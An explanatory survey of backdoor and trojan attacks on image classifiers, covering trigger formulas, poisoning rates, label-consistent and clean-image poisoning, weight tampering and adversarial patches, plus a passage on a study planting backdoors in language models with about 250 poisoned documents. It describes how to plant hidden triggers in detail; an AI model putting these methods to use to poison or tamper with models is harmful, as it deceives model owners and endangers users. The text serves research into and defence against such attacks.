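# Backdoor triggers as planted shortcuts, and their defensive use in classifiers

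## What a backdoor is and how its success is measured

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Attackers use backdoors to force errors. In a smaller body of work, designers use the same technique for defence by planting their own cues.

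Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave one of the earliest demonstrations of a backdoor in *BadNets*. They trained a system to find road signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The normally trained version had an average accuracy of 90.0%, and a version they had tampered with had 89.3%, so a buyer who compared the two on ordinary photographs would have had little reason to reject the tampered one. They then added a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, to images of stop signs, and the tampered version classified 90.3% of these as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck to it.

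### Why training lets such a cue in

A classifier is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its weights. To train one, a designer collects images with their correct labels and picks a loss, a number that rises as the classifier's outputs move away from those labels. An algorithm then changes the weights little by little to bring the total loss down. Written out, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

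L(F_θ(x₁), y₁) + L(F_θ(x₂), y₂) + … + L(F_θ(x_N), y_N)

where x₁ to x_N are the training images, y₁ to y_N their labels, F_θ(x) the classifier's output for image x, and L the loss on a single image.

This sum does not depend on why an image has its label. Suppose every stop sign in the training set had a red octagon and also a scratch in the lower left corner, and no other sign had either. Weights that respond to the scratch would lower the loss just as well as weights that respond to the octagon. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this for a simple two-class model. In that model, the loss depends only on how strongly each feature correlates with the label, so training uses any feature that correlates, including ones that mean nothing to a person.

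A cue is any property of an input that a classifier can use to predict the label. The octagon is a task feature because it is part of what "stop sign" means and still predicts the label when conditions change. The scratch has only a spurious correlation with the label, a statistical link that does not come from the label's meaning. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, traces such links to two origins. Some exist in the world, since waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do. Others come from the way people collect data, as when only the waterbird pictures in a collection have a photographer's signature. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious, because whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task and not on the correlation's strength. For someone who wants to classify habitats, the water is the task feature and the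 bird is incidental.

A spurious correlation in the data does harm once a model relies on it, and this reliance is usually called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more demanding conditions, such as use in the real world. The word also refers to the cue behind the rule, a property that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. Designers normally split one collection of data at random into a training part and a test part, so that both have the same statistical make-up. Under this definition, a shortcut performs well on the test part but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set, where a rule that uses task features would still succeed.

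Their medical example shows that this can happen without an attacker. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict the diagnosis fairly well from that hospital's rate of pneumonia. Testing on more images from the original hospitals could not have exposed this rule, because the token predicted the label there too.

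### The trigger, in symbols

The attacker's wish is easy to state. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, define a backdoored classifier M by two conditions that hold for any clean image x with true label y:

M(x) = y and M(B(x)) = t

Here B is the operation that adds the trigger, and t is the target class, the label that the attacker wants triggered images to receive. Real attacks meet both conditions for most images, seldom for all of them. For a patch such as the yellow square, B has a simple form:

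x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

- x is the original image, stored as a grid of brightness values, and x′ is the image after the attacker has added the trigger.
- p is the pattern, on a grid of the same size.
- m is the mask, a third grid with values from 0 to 1 that fixes where the pattern goes and how strongly it shows.
- ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel: each value in one grid times the value at the same place in the other.

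A pixel keeps its original value where m is 0 and takes the pattern's value where m is 1. Values of m between 0 and 1 mix the two. For example, with an original brightness of 0.30, a pattern brightness of 1.00 and a mask value of 0.2, the new pixel is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.44, a faint tint that a person could easily miss. *UMD* (2023), a paper on detecting backdoors, restricts m to zeros and ones, which gives a sticker with hard edges. Some triggers don't fit this formula, since an attacker can also warp the whole image slightly and use the warp as the trigger.

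If the attacker plants the backdoor through the training set, the poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered. With 8,000 training images, a rate of 5% means 400 altered images. Not all papers calculate the rate this way. In their experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues added altered copies and kept the originals, so a nominal rate of 10% means that one in eleven images in the enlarged set is altered.

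### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary images, without the trigger, that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. In the notation of *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026), with ŷ(x) for the model's predicted label and T for the operation that adds the trigger, they are two probabilities:

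clean accuracy = P[ŷ(x) = y]

attack success rate = P[ŷ(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t]

A hypothetical test set of 1,000 signs contains 400 stop signs, 300 warning signs and 300 speed-limit signs. The attacker's target class is the speed limit. A tester runs a normal model and a backdoored one on the clean signs, then puts a sticker on the 700 stop and warning signs and runs both models again.

| | Honest model | Backdoored model |
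|---|---|---|
| Clean signs classified correctly, of 1,000 | 951 | 950 |
| Clean accuracy | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| Stickered stop and warning signs classified as speed limits, of 700 | 14 | 693 |
| Attack success rate | 2.0% | 99.0% |

The models' results on clean signs differ by one image. Clean signs don't have the sticker, so the backdoored model could misread every stickered sign without changing the first two rows.

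The second count excludes the 300 speed-limit signs because a model can classify them as speed-limit signs without responding to the trigger. Suppose the model without a backdoor classifies 285 of them correctly, with or without the sticker. Including them would give it an apparent success rate of 29.9% (14 + 285 = 299 of 1,000 signs) with no attack. Some published definitions don't exclude images that already belong to the target class. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole test distribution, so readers comparing success rates across papers have to check which images were counted.

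Real experiments have given results close to those of the invented one. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 8,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They poisoned 5% of the images by stamping a white square of 3 × 3 pixels into the corner and relabelling them as zeros. Clean accuracy on 2,000 test digits was 90.10%, compared with 90.05% without poisoning, a difference of one image. The attack success rate, measured only on digits other than zero, was 98.56%. When they instead gave random wrong labels to 5% of the images and added no square, the same classifier's accuracy fell by 2.4 points, which an ordinary test would show. Across two datasets, three kinds of classifier and three poisoning rates, the backdoor's success rate never fell below 96.67%. The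 classifiers were small and the images easy to classify. The experiments also used a single fixed random seed, so a difference of one or two images is not meaningful, but the difference between the two attacks is far larger than that.

Average clean accuracy can also hide a larger drop in one class. In the road-sign case, the average fell by only 0.7 points, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. A buyer who checked each class separately would have had reason to question the model.

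Defenders who repair a model want it to label triggered images correctly, as well as to have a low attack success rate. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark that tests many attacks against many defences, therefore also measures robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model labels correctly. No image can count towards both the attack success rate and robust accuracy, so the two add up to at most 100%. Suppose a repair lowers the success rate on the 700 stickered signs from 99% to 5%, and the model now reads 60% of them correctly. It still misclassifies the remaining 35%, but not as the attacker's class.

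### Three points of attack

An attacker can interfere with the training data, the weights, or the input at test time, and each route requires different access. Data poisoning requires a way to get altered examples into the training set, but no access to the model. Tampering with the weights requires access to the finished model, perhaps as a file on a public repository or in the memory of the device that runs it. The training data can then be clean, so inspecting them would reveal nothing. *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, lists malicious code as a further route. Such code can also leave the owner's data clean if it runs during training.

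An attacker can also leave the training data and weights unchanged and exploit a weakness the model already has at test time. The altered input is then called an adversarial example. It may differ from the original by changes too small to see, or it may contain an adversarial patch, a visible pattern optimised against a trained model. Gu and colleagues used stop signs to explain how this differs from a backdoor. Other researchers had already computed stickers that made a network without a backdoor misclassify a stop sign, but they had to use whatever pattern worked. A backdoor attacker chooses the pattern first, such as a plain yellow square that attracts little notice, and then makes the model respond to it.

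A backdoor also requires someone to show the model the trigger at test time, which blurs the categories in the literature. Abbasi and colleagues sort attacks by three injection stages that match the three points above, but they place the same attack, in which a generator makes a new trigger for every image, under both data poisoning and test-time injection. One way to classify such an attack is to check whether a model trained without tampering would make the same error. If it would, the attacker has found an existing weakness rather than planted a backdoor.

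### Two meanings of "robust feature"

A robust feature stays predictive under some kind of change. Researchers use the term for two quite different kinds of change, and a claim about robust features can be true for one kind but false for the other.

The change may be a shift in the data. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study a model of such a shift with two attributes. The first always agrees with the label. The second, like the water behind a waterbird, agrees with the label in, say, 95% of the training examples but only half of a balanced test set, where it carries no information about the label. A feature that is robust to this shift resembles the first attribute, which is close to a task feature.

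Ilyas and colleagues have the other change in mind, a small adversarial perturbation of the image. They treat a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number, for instance a score for how furry the animal looks, and write the two possible labels as +1 and −1. A feature is useful if its score tends to agree in sign with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if this still holds after an adversary has done the worst that the rules allow:

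E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

where δ is the perturbation and Δ the set of permitted ones, for example all changes that move no pixel by more than a fixed amount. A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust: it helps on ordinary images, and an adversary can turn it against the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues argue that many adversarial examples work this way, though they left room for other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the name "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights and do not directly use such features.

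Khan and Abusager's white square is robust in only one of the two senses. In the poisoned training set, it is robust to small perturbations because it raises the brightness of nine pixels in a dark corner from about 0 to 1. An adversary who may change each pixel by at most 0.1 can dim the square to 0.9 or brighten an empty corner to 0.1, and the two remain easy to tell apart. The square is not robust to a change of data, because outside that training set it has nothing to do with which digit someone wrote.

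Adversarial training can similarly increase a model's reliance on backgrounds, according to Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. In this kind of training, the designer adds perturbed images so that the model learns to withstand them. The researchers took 20 adversarially trained networks and compared their accuracy when each object was placed on a background from its own class and on a random one. Ten of the networks had been trained against perturbations of limited total size, and in nine of these, random backgrounds reduced accuracy more than in their ordinarily trained counterparts. In one network the relative drop was 18.9%, against 9.7% after ordinary training. The researchers' explanation is that when a model uses both the background and the object, an adversary must divide a limited perturbation between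 them, so relying on the background helps the model withstand the attack. The effect was weaker when the limit applied to each pixel separately, with five of ten networks showing a larger drop than their counterparts.

Wang and colleagues have since found conditions under which the conflict disappears. In their analysis and in experiments on synthetic data, perturbations with a limit on each separate value reduced reliance on the misleading attribute when its correlation with the label was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, the perturbations still helped, provided the attribute that determined the label was easier to learn than the misleading one.

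## Teaching a classifier a trigger through its training data

In data poisoning, the victim does the training, and the backdoor comes out of the ordinary search for weights that lower the loss. A typical attack runs in this order:

1. Choose some training images.
2. Add the trigger to each of them.
3. Label them as the target class.
4. Let the victim train the classifier as usual on clean and poisoned images together.
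5. At test time, show the classifier an image with the trigger.

Later variants mostly keep the order and change which images the attacker picks, what the trigger looks like, or whether the label is false.

### BadNets on digits and road signs

Gu and colleagues first worked through these steps on the MNIST digits. They used a convolutional network, whose early layers pass small filters over the image to detect local patterns. When trained without poisoned data, it classified 99.5% of the digits correctly. The triggers included a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom right corner. That corner was dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

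One version of the attack aimed to make the network label triggered images of one digit as another specific digit. The researchers tried all 90 such pairs with the single-pixel trigger. The error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the normal network's, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits failed to receive the attacker's label.

Another version trained the network to label every triggered digit as the next one up, so a 3 became a 4 and a 4 became a 5. This was harder because the network had to detect the trigger and still recognise the digit. It gave the shifted label on more than 99% of triggered images, and its average error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the normal network. A trigger can therefore work together with the task features instead of overriding them.

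For road signs, the training set had 8,612 photographs with a box marked around each sign. The researchers used the boxes to scale the sticker to the sign, though they couldn't match the sign's angle. Besides the yellow square, they tried small pictures of a bomb and a flower. The classifier labeled 94.2% of stop signs with the bomb and 93.7% of those with the flower as speed-limit signs. The flower left average clean accuracy at 90.2%, about the same as without tampering. The bomb reduced it to 87.1%, and accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which made that attack easier to notice.

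A network trained to give any sign with a yellow square a random wrong label classified 1.3% of such signs correctly. A normal network classified 82.0% of signs with the same square correctly, so only a small part of the failure comes from the square covering part of the sign.

The backdoor partly survived retraining. A user might download the poisoned American network, keep its convolutional layers, and retrain the remaining layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. In the experiment, a network made this way scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly higher than the 72.7% scored by a network made from an untampered original. When the signs carried the trigger, the poisoned network's accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the untampered one scored 70.2%. The attacker no longer chose the wrong answer but could still cause errors, even though the user had retrained the model only on clean data.

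### Fainter triggers and wearable ones

A bright sticker in a training picture is easy to see, but that hardly matters if the attacker also runs the training, as Gu and colleagues assumed. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, considered a weaker attacker, such as an insider who can slip a few pictures into a company's training set but knows nothing about its model or the rest of its data. This attacker has good reason to make the trigger hard to notice.

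A blended trigger uses the patch formula with the same mask value, α, at every pixel. The attacker can choose a low α for the training images, which someone may inspect, and a higher α at test time.

The researchers tried this on a face-recognition network, using about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They blended a pattern of random noise into 115 additional training pictures at α = 0.2 and labelled all of them as one target person. When they applied the pattern at test time, the attack success rate was 1.83% at α = 0.1, 53.74% at α = 0.2 and 97.43% at α = 0.5. These figures count only predictions the network gave a probability above 0.85. Accuracy on clean images was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning.

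Blending changes the whole image, so the attacker has to edit the file that reaches the classifier. Someone in front of a camera can't edit the file but can wear glasses. When Chen and colleagues pasted medium-sized purple sunglasses onto 57 training faces, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. The glasses did not have to be tailored to the wearer.

When the purple sunglasses were faint in the training pictures (α = 0.2) and at full strength at test time, the attack also succeeded more than 90% of the time with 57 poisoned pictures. With large black-framed reading glasses, the same number of pictures gave a success rate of only 7.25%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. With 577 poisoned pictures, the success rate exceeded 90% for every pair of glasses they tried.

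Real glasses were less predictable triggers. The researchers photographed five people from five angles, in a pair of sunglasses and in a pair of reading glasses. Edited pictures alone did not plant a backdoor that worked on these photographs, so the poisoned set had to include real ones. Each test used a person whose photographs were not in that set. With 20 real photographs and 20 edited ones, the sunglasses triggered the backdoor in every test photograph of two of the people, but for the others the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned pictures. Each rate is based on only five photographs, so a single photograph changes it by 20 percentage points.

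### Keeping the labels correct

The attacks described so far give the poisoned images wrong labels, which can expose them even if the trigger is hard to see. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested how easily such images could be found in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to compute the loss on each image in a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 with the highest loss, and a person could see that their labels were wrong.

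An attacker could instead poison only images that already belong to the target class, such as by stamping the trigger on birds and leaving the label "bird". This hardly works. Even with 1,250 of the 5,000 images in a class stamped, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The classifier can still recognise the birds by their task features, so learning to respond to the stamp lowers the loss very little.

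Turner and colleagues therefore made the task features less useful before adding the trigger. In their more effective method, they take an image x with its correct label y and a separate, already trained classifier with weights θ. They then search for the small change that makes this classifier do worst:

x_adv = the image x′ that maximises L(x′, y, θ), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

L is the loss, and ε limits the distance from the original image. Most experiments used ε = 300, with brightness values from 0 to 255. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is a change of about 5 per value. A person still sees a bird, but a network detects features that point to another class. A second method uses an image generator to move the picture part of the way towards another class.

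After this step, 75 correctly labelled poisoned images gave success rates above 50% for half of the classes. Images that were stamped with the trigger but otherwise unchanged had no effect when there were fewer than 300 of them. During training, the researchers also measured the loss on the poisoned images with the trigger removed. It stayed high throughout, so the network was relying on the trigger to classify them.

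However, removing the task features altogether does not help the attacker. When the researchers added random noise to the poisoned images instead, a little noise strengthened the attack but a lot ruined it. Their explanation is that a network can learn to follow the trigger when nothing else is visible and still ignore it on a normal photograph, where a clear object indicates a different class. The poisoned images have to contain competing evidence so that the network learns to follow the trigger despite it.

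When all 5,000 training images of the target class carried the trigger, the network came to depend on it so completely that it misclassified every clean image of that class.

Data augmentation, the common practice of randomly flipping and cropping training images, can also interfere with a trigger by moving a corner mark or cutting it off. It made a trigger in one corner almost useless. But when Turner and colleagues repeated the mark in all four corners, suitably mirrored, augmentation made the attack stronger. They suspect that augmentation made the task harder, which pushed the network to rely on the mark as an easier cue. The attack also worked with a faint mark that changed brightness by only 16 out of 255, as long as at least 300 training images (0.6% of the set) were poisoned and the attacker used the full-strength mark at test time.

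### Triggers that differ from image to image

Many defences search for one reusable pattern, such as a fixed patch that looks the same in every poisoned image. Some attacks avoid using one. In the generator attack mentioned earlier, which Abbasi and colleagues call input-aware, each trigger fails on other images. *SoK* describes two other designs. SSBA uses a network to hide a string chosen by the attacker in each image, as a faint disturbance that depends on the image. WaNet slightly bends the whole image, following a smooth random field, rather than adding a pattern.

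The WaNet procedure warps 10% of the training images and gives them the target label. It applies a warp with added noise to another 20% and keeps their correct labels. This second group presumably teaches the network to respond to the attacker's particular warp rather than to distortion in general.

Subtler triggers need more poisoned data. In the *SoK* experiments, with 2% of the training images poisoned, the success rate reached 99% for a plain patch, at most 90% for SSBA and at most 59% for WaNet. With 0.5% poisoned, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet 12%. The comparison puts WaNet at a disadvantage, because its own procedure relabels 10% of the images. *SoK* also retrained only part of each network, which it found makes backdoors harder to plant. The results are therefore more informative about an attacker with little access than about how well a warp works when the attacker runs the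 training.

### False labels on untouched pictures

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) considers a company that collects its own photographs and pays an outside firm to label them. The labellers can't add anything to the pictures, but they can look for a property that some pictures already have. In the paper's simple example, an attacker gives every picture taken on a cloudy day the label of the target class. These false labels create a spurious correlation between clouds and that class, which the classifier may then learn.

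Cloudy weather would be an awkward trigger, since the attacker can't set how many pictures have it or add it to a new one unnoticed. The proposed attack uses a score instead. It takes a small square in the bottom right corner of the image, multiplies each brightness value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

g(x) = K ⊙ x₁ + K ⊙ x₂ + K ⊙ x₃

x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the red, green and blue values in the square, K is the grid of weights, and ⊙ here includes adding up the products. The attacker ranks all training images by score and gives those at the top the target label. With 50,000 images and a limit of 1% false labels, the attacker relabels the top 500.

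The cut-off has to suit the attacker's quota of false labels. If the chosen property were more common than the quota, some images with the property would keep their true labels and contradict the rule. If it were much rarer, the network would have too few examples to learn from. The score is simple so that the network learns it before some other cue. At test time, an image whose score is already high enough activates the backdoor without modification. The attacker can push other images over the cut-off with a small change to the corner.

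The paper therefore distinguishes the attack's natural success rate, on unaltered images, from its manual success rate, on altered ones. Natural successes make the attack easier to notice. If test images resemble the training images, about 1% of them will also score above the threshold in the example above, and a network that has learned the rule will misclassify nearly all of these with no attacker present. Inspection could also reveal the false labels, although a company that outsources labelling usually expects some mistakes.

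### How much poison, how large a trigger, and where

Papers on backdoors use such different triggers and poisoning rates that their results are hard to compare. *SoK* therefore compares more than 10,000 backdoored classifiers, trained with four network designs and three image collections. The triggers were squares with sides of 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width and height, in one of five positions and one of three colours. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.5% to 2%.

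Success generally rose with the poisoning rate, but the size of the trigger mattered more. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and a black square in the bottom right corner, widening the square from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised one network's success rate from 40% to more than 90%. With the largest square, changing the poisoning rate often made little difference. The comparison is reasonably fair, since widening the square from 4% to 8% quadruples its area and raising the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 2% quadruples the number of poisoned images. However, the pattern may not hold outside these ranges, especially at poisoning rates well below 0.5%.

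No trigger position or colour worked best on every dataset. Small triggers did worse in the middle of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, where the digit or object usually is. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and less regular framing, triggers in the corners mostly failed and those in the middle worked. Black squares failed in the dark corners of MNIST images. In one CIFAR-10 test with the smallest square and 0.5% poisoning, changing the colour from black to white raised the success rate from 10% to almost 90%.

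The 10% in that case probably reflects no real success, because the *SoK* formula appears to include images from the target class, which make up a tenth of the test set.

Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in almost every setting. The largest drop was about two points, for ResNet on TinyImageNet at the highest poisoning rate. The researchers also suggest that networks with more capacity are more vulnerable, since VGG, the largest of the four, was usually the easiest to attack and AlexNet the hardest. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only four networks, which differ in many other ways, and the researchers were unsure why AlexNet resisted.

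All of these tests put the trigger in the same place during training and testing. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3 × 3 square in one corner, then shifted the square by two or three pixels at test time. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey parts of the square also weakened the attack, but brightening them did not. Mirroring the whole image before classification reduced the success rate from 100% to 1.1% in one network.

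This sensitivity matters for attacks in the physical world, where distance and camera angle vary. An attacker can prepare for it by randomly shifting, scaling or flipping the poisoned images during training. The road-sign photographs used by Gu and colleagues already varied somewhat in this way, because the signs and the stickers on them appeared at many sizes. That may be why a real Post-it note worked as a trigger. According to Abbasi and colleagues, physical triggers in later tests with sunglasses, stickers and T-shirts worked under many conditions but were sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

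### Share or number

Poisoning rates in successful attacks vary widely. Gu and colleagues used 10% or more, while Turner and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with about 75 mislabelled images, or 0.15%. Chen and colleagues used 115 blended faces, about 0.02% of their collection. In another of their attacks, five noisy copies of one person's photograph, labelled with another person's name, gave a 100% success rate in all ten trials. The copies were less than 0.001% of the images, but the backdoor responded only to near-copies of that photograph.

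We can't tell from these experiments whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters, because the triggers, networks and datasets changed too. The very low shares in the face experiments are also misleading. The collection had about 470 pictures per person on average, so 115 poisoned ones could make up a fifth of the target person's pictures. Each pass through the data used 90 pictures of every person, however many were available, so adding pictures of other people would not have made the poisoned ones rarer in training.

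A proper test of whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data keeps the number fixed while the clean data grow. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published such a test on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. If an attacker had needed to control a fixed share of the data, the number of poisoned documents would have had to grow by the same factor.

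A plausible reason for this result is that clean examples do not contain the trigger, so adding more of them provides no evidence against the rule the classifier learns from the poisoned ones. The same reasoning suggests that clean-image attacks are an exception. Their trigger occurs naturally, so a larger dataset contains more images with it, and these images contradict the rule unless the attacker falsifies their labels too.

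The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is simple to learn. The experiment does not show that 250 documents would plant a more complicated behaviour or work in much larger models. It also did not involve image classifiers, for which the number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on the trigger, even when the dataset stays the same. Chen and colleagues also attacked a face-recognition network of which the victim retrained only the last layer. The random-noise pattern needed 11 poisoned pictures for a 99.86% success rate, while a blended cartoon needed 1,154 to reach 92.70%. An attacker may be able to rely on a roughly constant number for a given trigger and task, but that number varies across triggers and tasks.

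### What access the attacks assume

| Attack | What the attacker changes in training | Where that access is plausible |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Adds a visible patch and a false label to 10% or more of the data | A hired firm trains the model, or the user downloads a trained one |
| Blended pattern or glasses | Adds tens or hundreds of pictures with false labels | An insider helps to collect the data |
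| Label-consistent | Perturbs and marks pictures but keeps their labels correct | The victim takes pictures from outside and checks the labels |
| WaNet | Warps 30% of the images, a third of them with false labels | The attacker runs the training |
| Clean-image | Changes a small share of the labels | An outside firm labels the company's pictures |

The insider with a few dozen pictures needs the least knowledge. Label-consistent poisoning is well suited to evading human checks, but Turner and colleagues generally assumed that the attacker knows the network design and training procedure and has access to similar data. When they relaxed this assumption by computing the perturbations with a different type of network trained on a different dataset, the attack became weaker but still worked. Clean-image attackers don't need to know the network, but they must see the whole training set to rank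 it.

The attacker also has to get the trigger into the classifier's input at test time. To blend a pattern into the whole image, warp it or slightly change the pixels in one corner, the attacker must edit the file before it reaches the classifier. This is realistic for a website that accepts uploaded photographs and much less so for a camera on a car. Stickers and glasses work without editing the file, but they have to work from angles that the attacker can't choose.

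Recent work on defences suggests which attacks researchers now expect. In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) list fixed patches, blended, distributed and input-specific triggers, and triggers whose appearance or position changes. They assume the attacker poisons part of the training data before the model goes into use. Yu and colleagues tested their detector on more than 5,000 backdoored models with 20 types of trigger. In one of their two scenarios, the attacker poisons the data, controls the training and uploads the finished model to a sharing platform. This is close to the threat Gu and colleagues described in 2017, and gives the attacker far more freedom than the insider had in the face-recognition experiments.

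## Triggers planted in the weights, and patches that need no planting

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a finished classifier without seeing its training data. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who downloads a published model, changes its weights and republishes it. Developers often keep their training data private, so this attacker has to construct substitute data. The attacker also finds a part of the network that an input pattern can strongly activate and designs a trigger to activate it, rather than picking a pattern for the network to learn.

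### Building a trigger around an existing unit

The layers of a network consist of units, each of which computes one number from the outputs of the layer before. Liu and colleagues' main example was a face-recognition network with 38 layers, which they attacked in four steps:

1. Choose a shape and position for the trigger, such as the outline of the Apple logo, and a unit in one of the middle layers.
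2. Adjust the pixels inside the shape until the unit's value is very high.
3. For each person the network can recognise, construct an image that it assigns to that person with high confidence.
4. Add the trigger to a copy of each image, and retrain the later layers. The plain image keeps its own person's label, and the copy gets the target person's.

The second step uses gradient descent, the same method that normally adjusts the weights in training. This time the weights stay fixed and the pixels change, so as to lower the cost

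(v − u(x))²

where x is an input that is zero everywhere outside the shape, u(x) is the unit's value for that input, and v is a high value set by the attacker.

Some units hardly respond to the pixels in the shape, so the attacker has to choose the unit carefully. Liu and colleagues chose the unit whose connections to the preceding layer had the largest total weight, ignoring signs. In one test, the optimisation raised this unit's value from 0 to 107. The trigger worked on 91.6% of faces from the network's original dataset, with a clean accuracy of 71.7%. With a randomly chosen unit, the optimisation could not move the value from 0, and the attack succeeded 47.4% of the time, with a clean accuracy of 57.3%.

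The third step starts from the average of many faces in a public collection and changes its pixels until the network assigns high confidence to a particular person. The result usually looks nothing like that person, but retraining on it helps preserve the network's old behaviour. The attack was much weaker when the researchers retrained the network without such images, using only public photographs with the trigger. The network then gave the target label to 99% of triggered faces from the public collection but to only 36% of triggered faces from its original dataset.

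Liu and colleagues also tested a trigger optimised to raise the target person's output directly, rather than to activate an inner unit. It worked on 18.7% of faces from the original dataset, compared with 100% for a trigger built around an inner unit. Clean accuracy was 78.0% in both cases. They explain that the pixels in a small shape may have too little influence on the output, and that there are no layers after the output for the attacker to retrain.

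With a trigger in the shape of the Apple logo, covering 7% of the image, the attack succeeded on 95.5% of faces from the original dataset and on every face from another dataset. Clean accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points to 75.4%. In models that recognised spoken numbers, a person's age or the attitude of a sentence, success rates ranged from 88.6% to 100%, and clean accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 3.5 points. In a simulator, a billboard carrying the trigger made a car driven by an attacked model turn right and leave the track.

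A loss of two or three points is larger than the loss in most of the poisoning experiments, and a user who knew the original model's score could notice it. The trigger also had to be fairly visible. In one series of tests, it worked on 98.8% of faces from the original dataset when fully opaque and on 36.2% when 70% transparent.

The attack ran on a laptop. The speech, age and sentence models each took about seven hours or less. By the paper's timings, the face network took about three and a half days, nearly all of it spent constructing the substitute images, although the text says a single day is enough for a very complex model.

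### Changing a few weights in a running model

An attacker who has broken into the computer running a model can alter its weights in memory. Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, tried to change as few weights as possible, since sending a whole new set to the machine might attract attention. Liu and colleagues fitted the trigger to the network, whereas Costales and colleagues used a fixed four-pixel trigger. They calculated how strongly the loss on a poisoned dataset depended on each weight, then retrained only the weights with the strongest effect.

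The CIFAR-10 network had about 45.9 million weights. Changing 250 weights in each of four layers, or 0.002% of the total, made it classify 92.8% of triggered images as dogs. The unaltered network classified 9.9% of them as dogs, roughly the share that did show dogs. Clean accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.2%. The attack required some training data, but with only 1% of the data and 1,000 altered weights per layer, its success rate was 93.5%, though clean accuracy fell further, to 91.3%. Because the attack changes the weights after the model is installed, a buyer who checked the model before installing it would not have found the backdoor.

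### Patches for a model nobody has altered

An adversarial patch works on a normally trained model. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a patch that would work in any scene, so they optimised it over many scenes at once. They looked for the patch p that maximises

E[log P(t | A(p, x, l, r))]

- A is the operation that puts the patch into an image.
- x is a randomly chosen training image.
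- l is a random location in the image.
- r is a random scaling and rotation of the patch.
- P(t | …) is the probability that the model gives to the target class t.
- E is the average over all these random choices.

The logarithm favours patches that work reasonably well in every scene. Suppose one patch gives the target class a probability of 0.5 in each of two scenes, and another gives it 0.98 in the first and 0.02 in the second. Their average probabilities are equal, but the average logarithm is −0.69 for the first patch and −1.97 for the second, so the first patch scores higher. Random locations and rotations similarly lower the score of a patch that works only in one corner or only when upright.

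The researchers' best-known example used VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. After the researchers placed a printed patch on the table, it classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence. This example covers only one scene, and VGG16 was one of the five networks they had used to optimise the patch.

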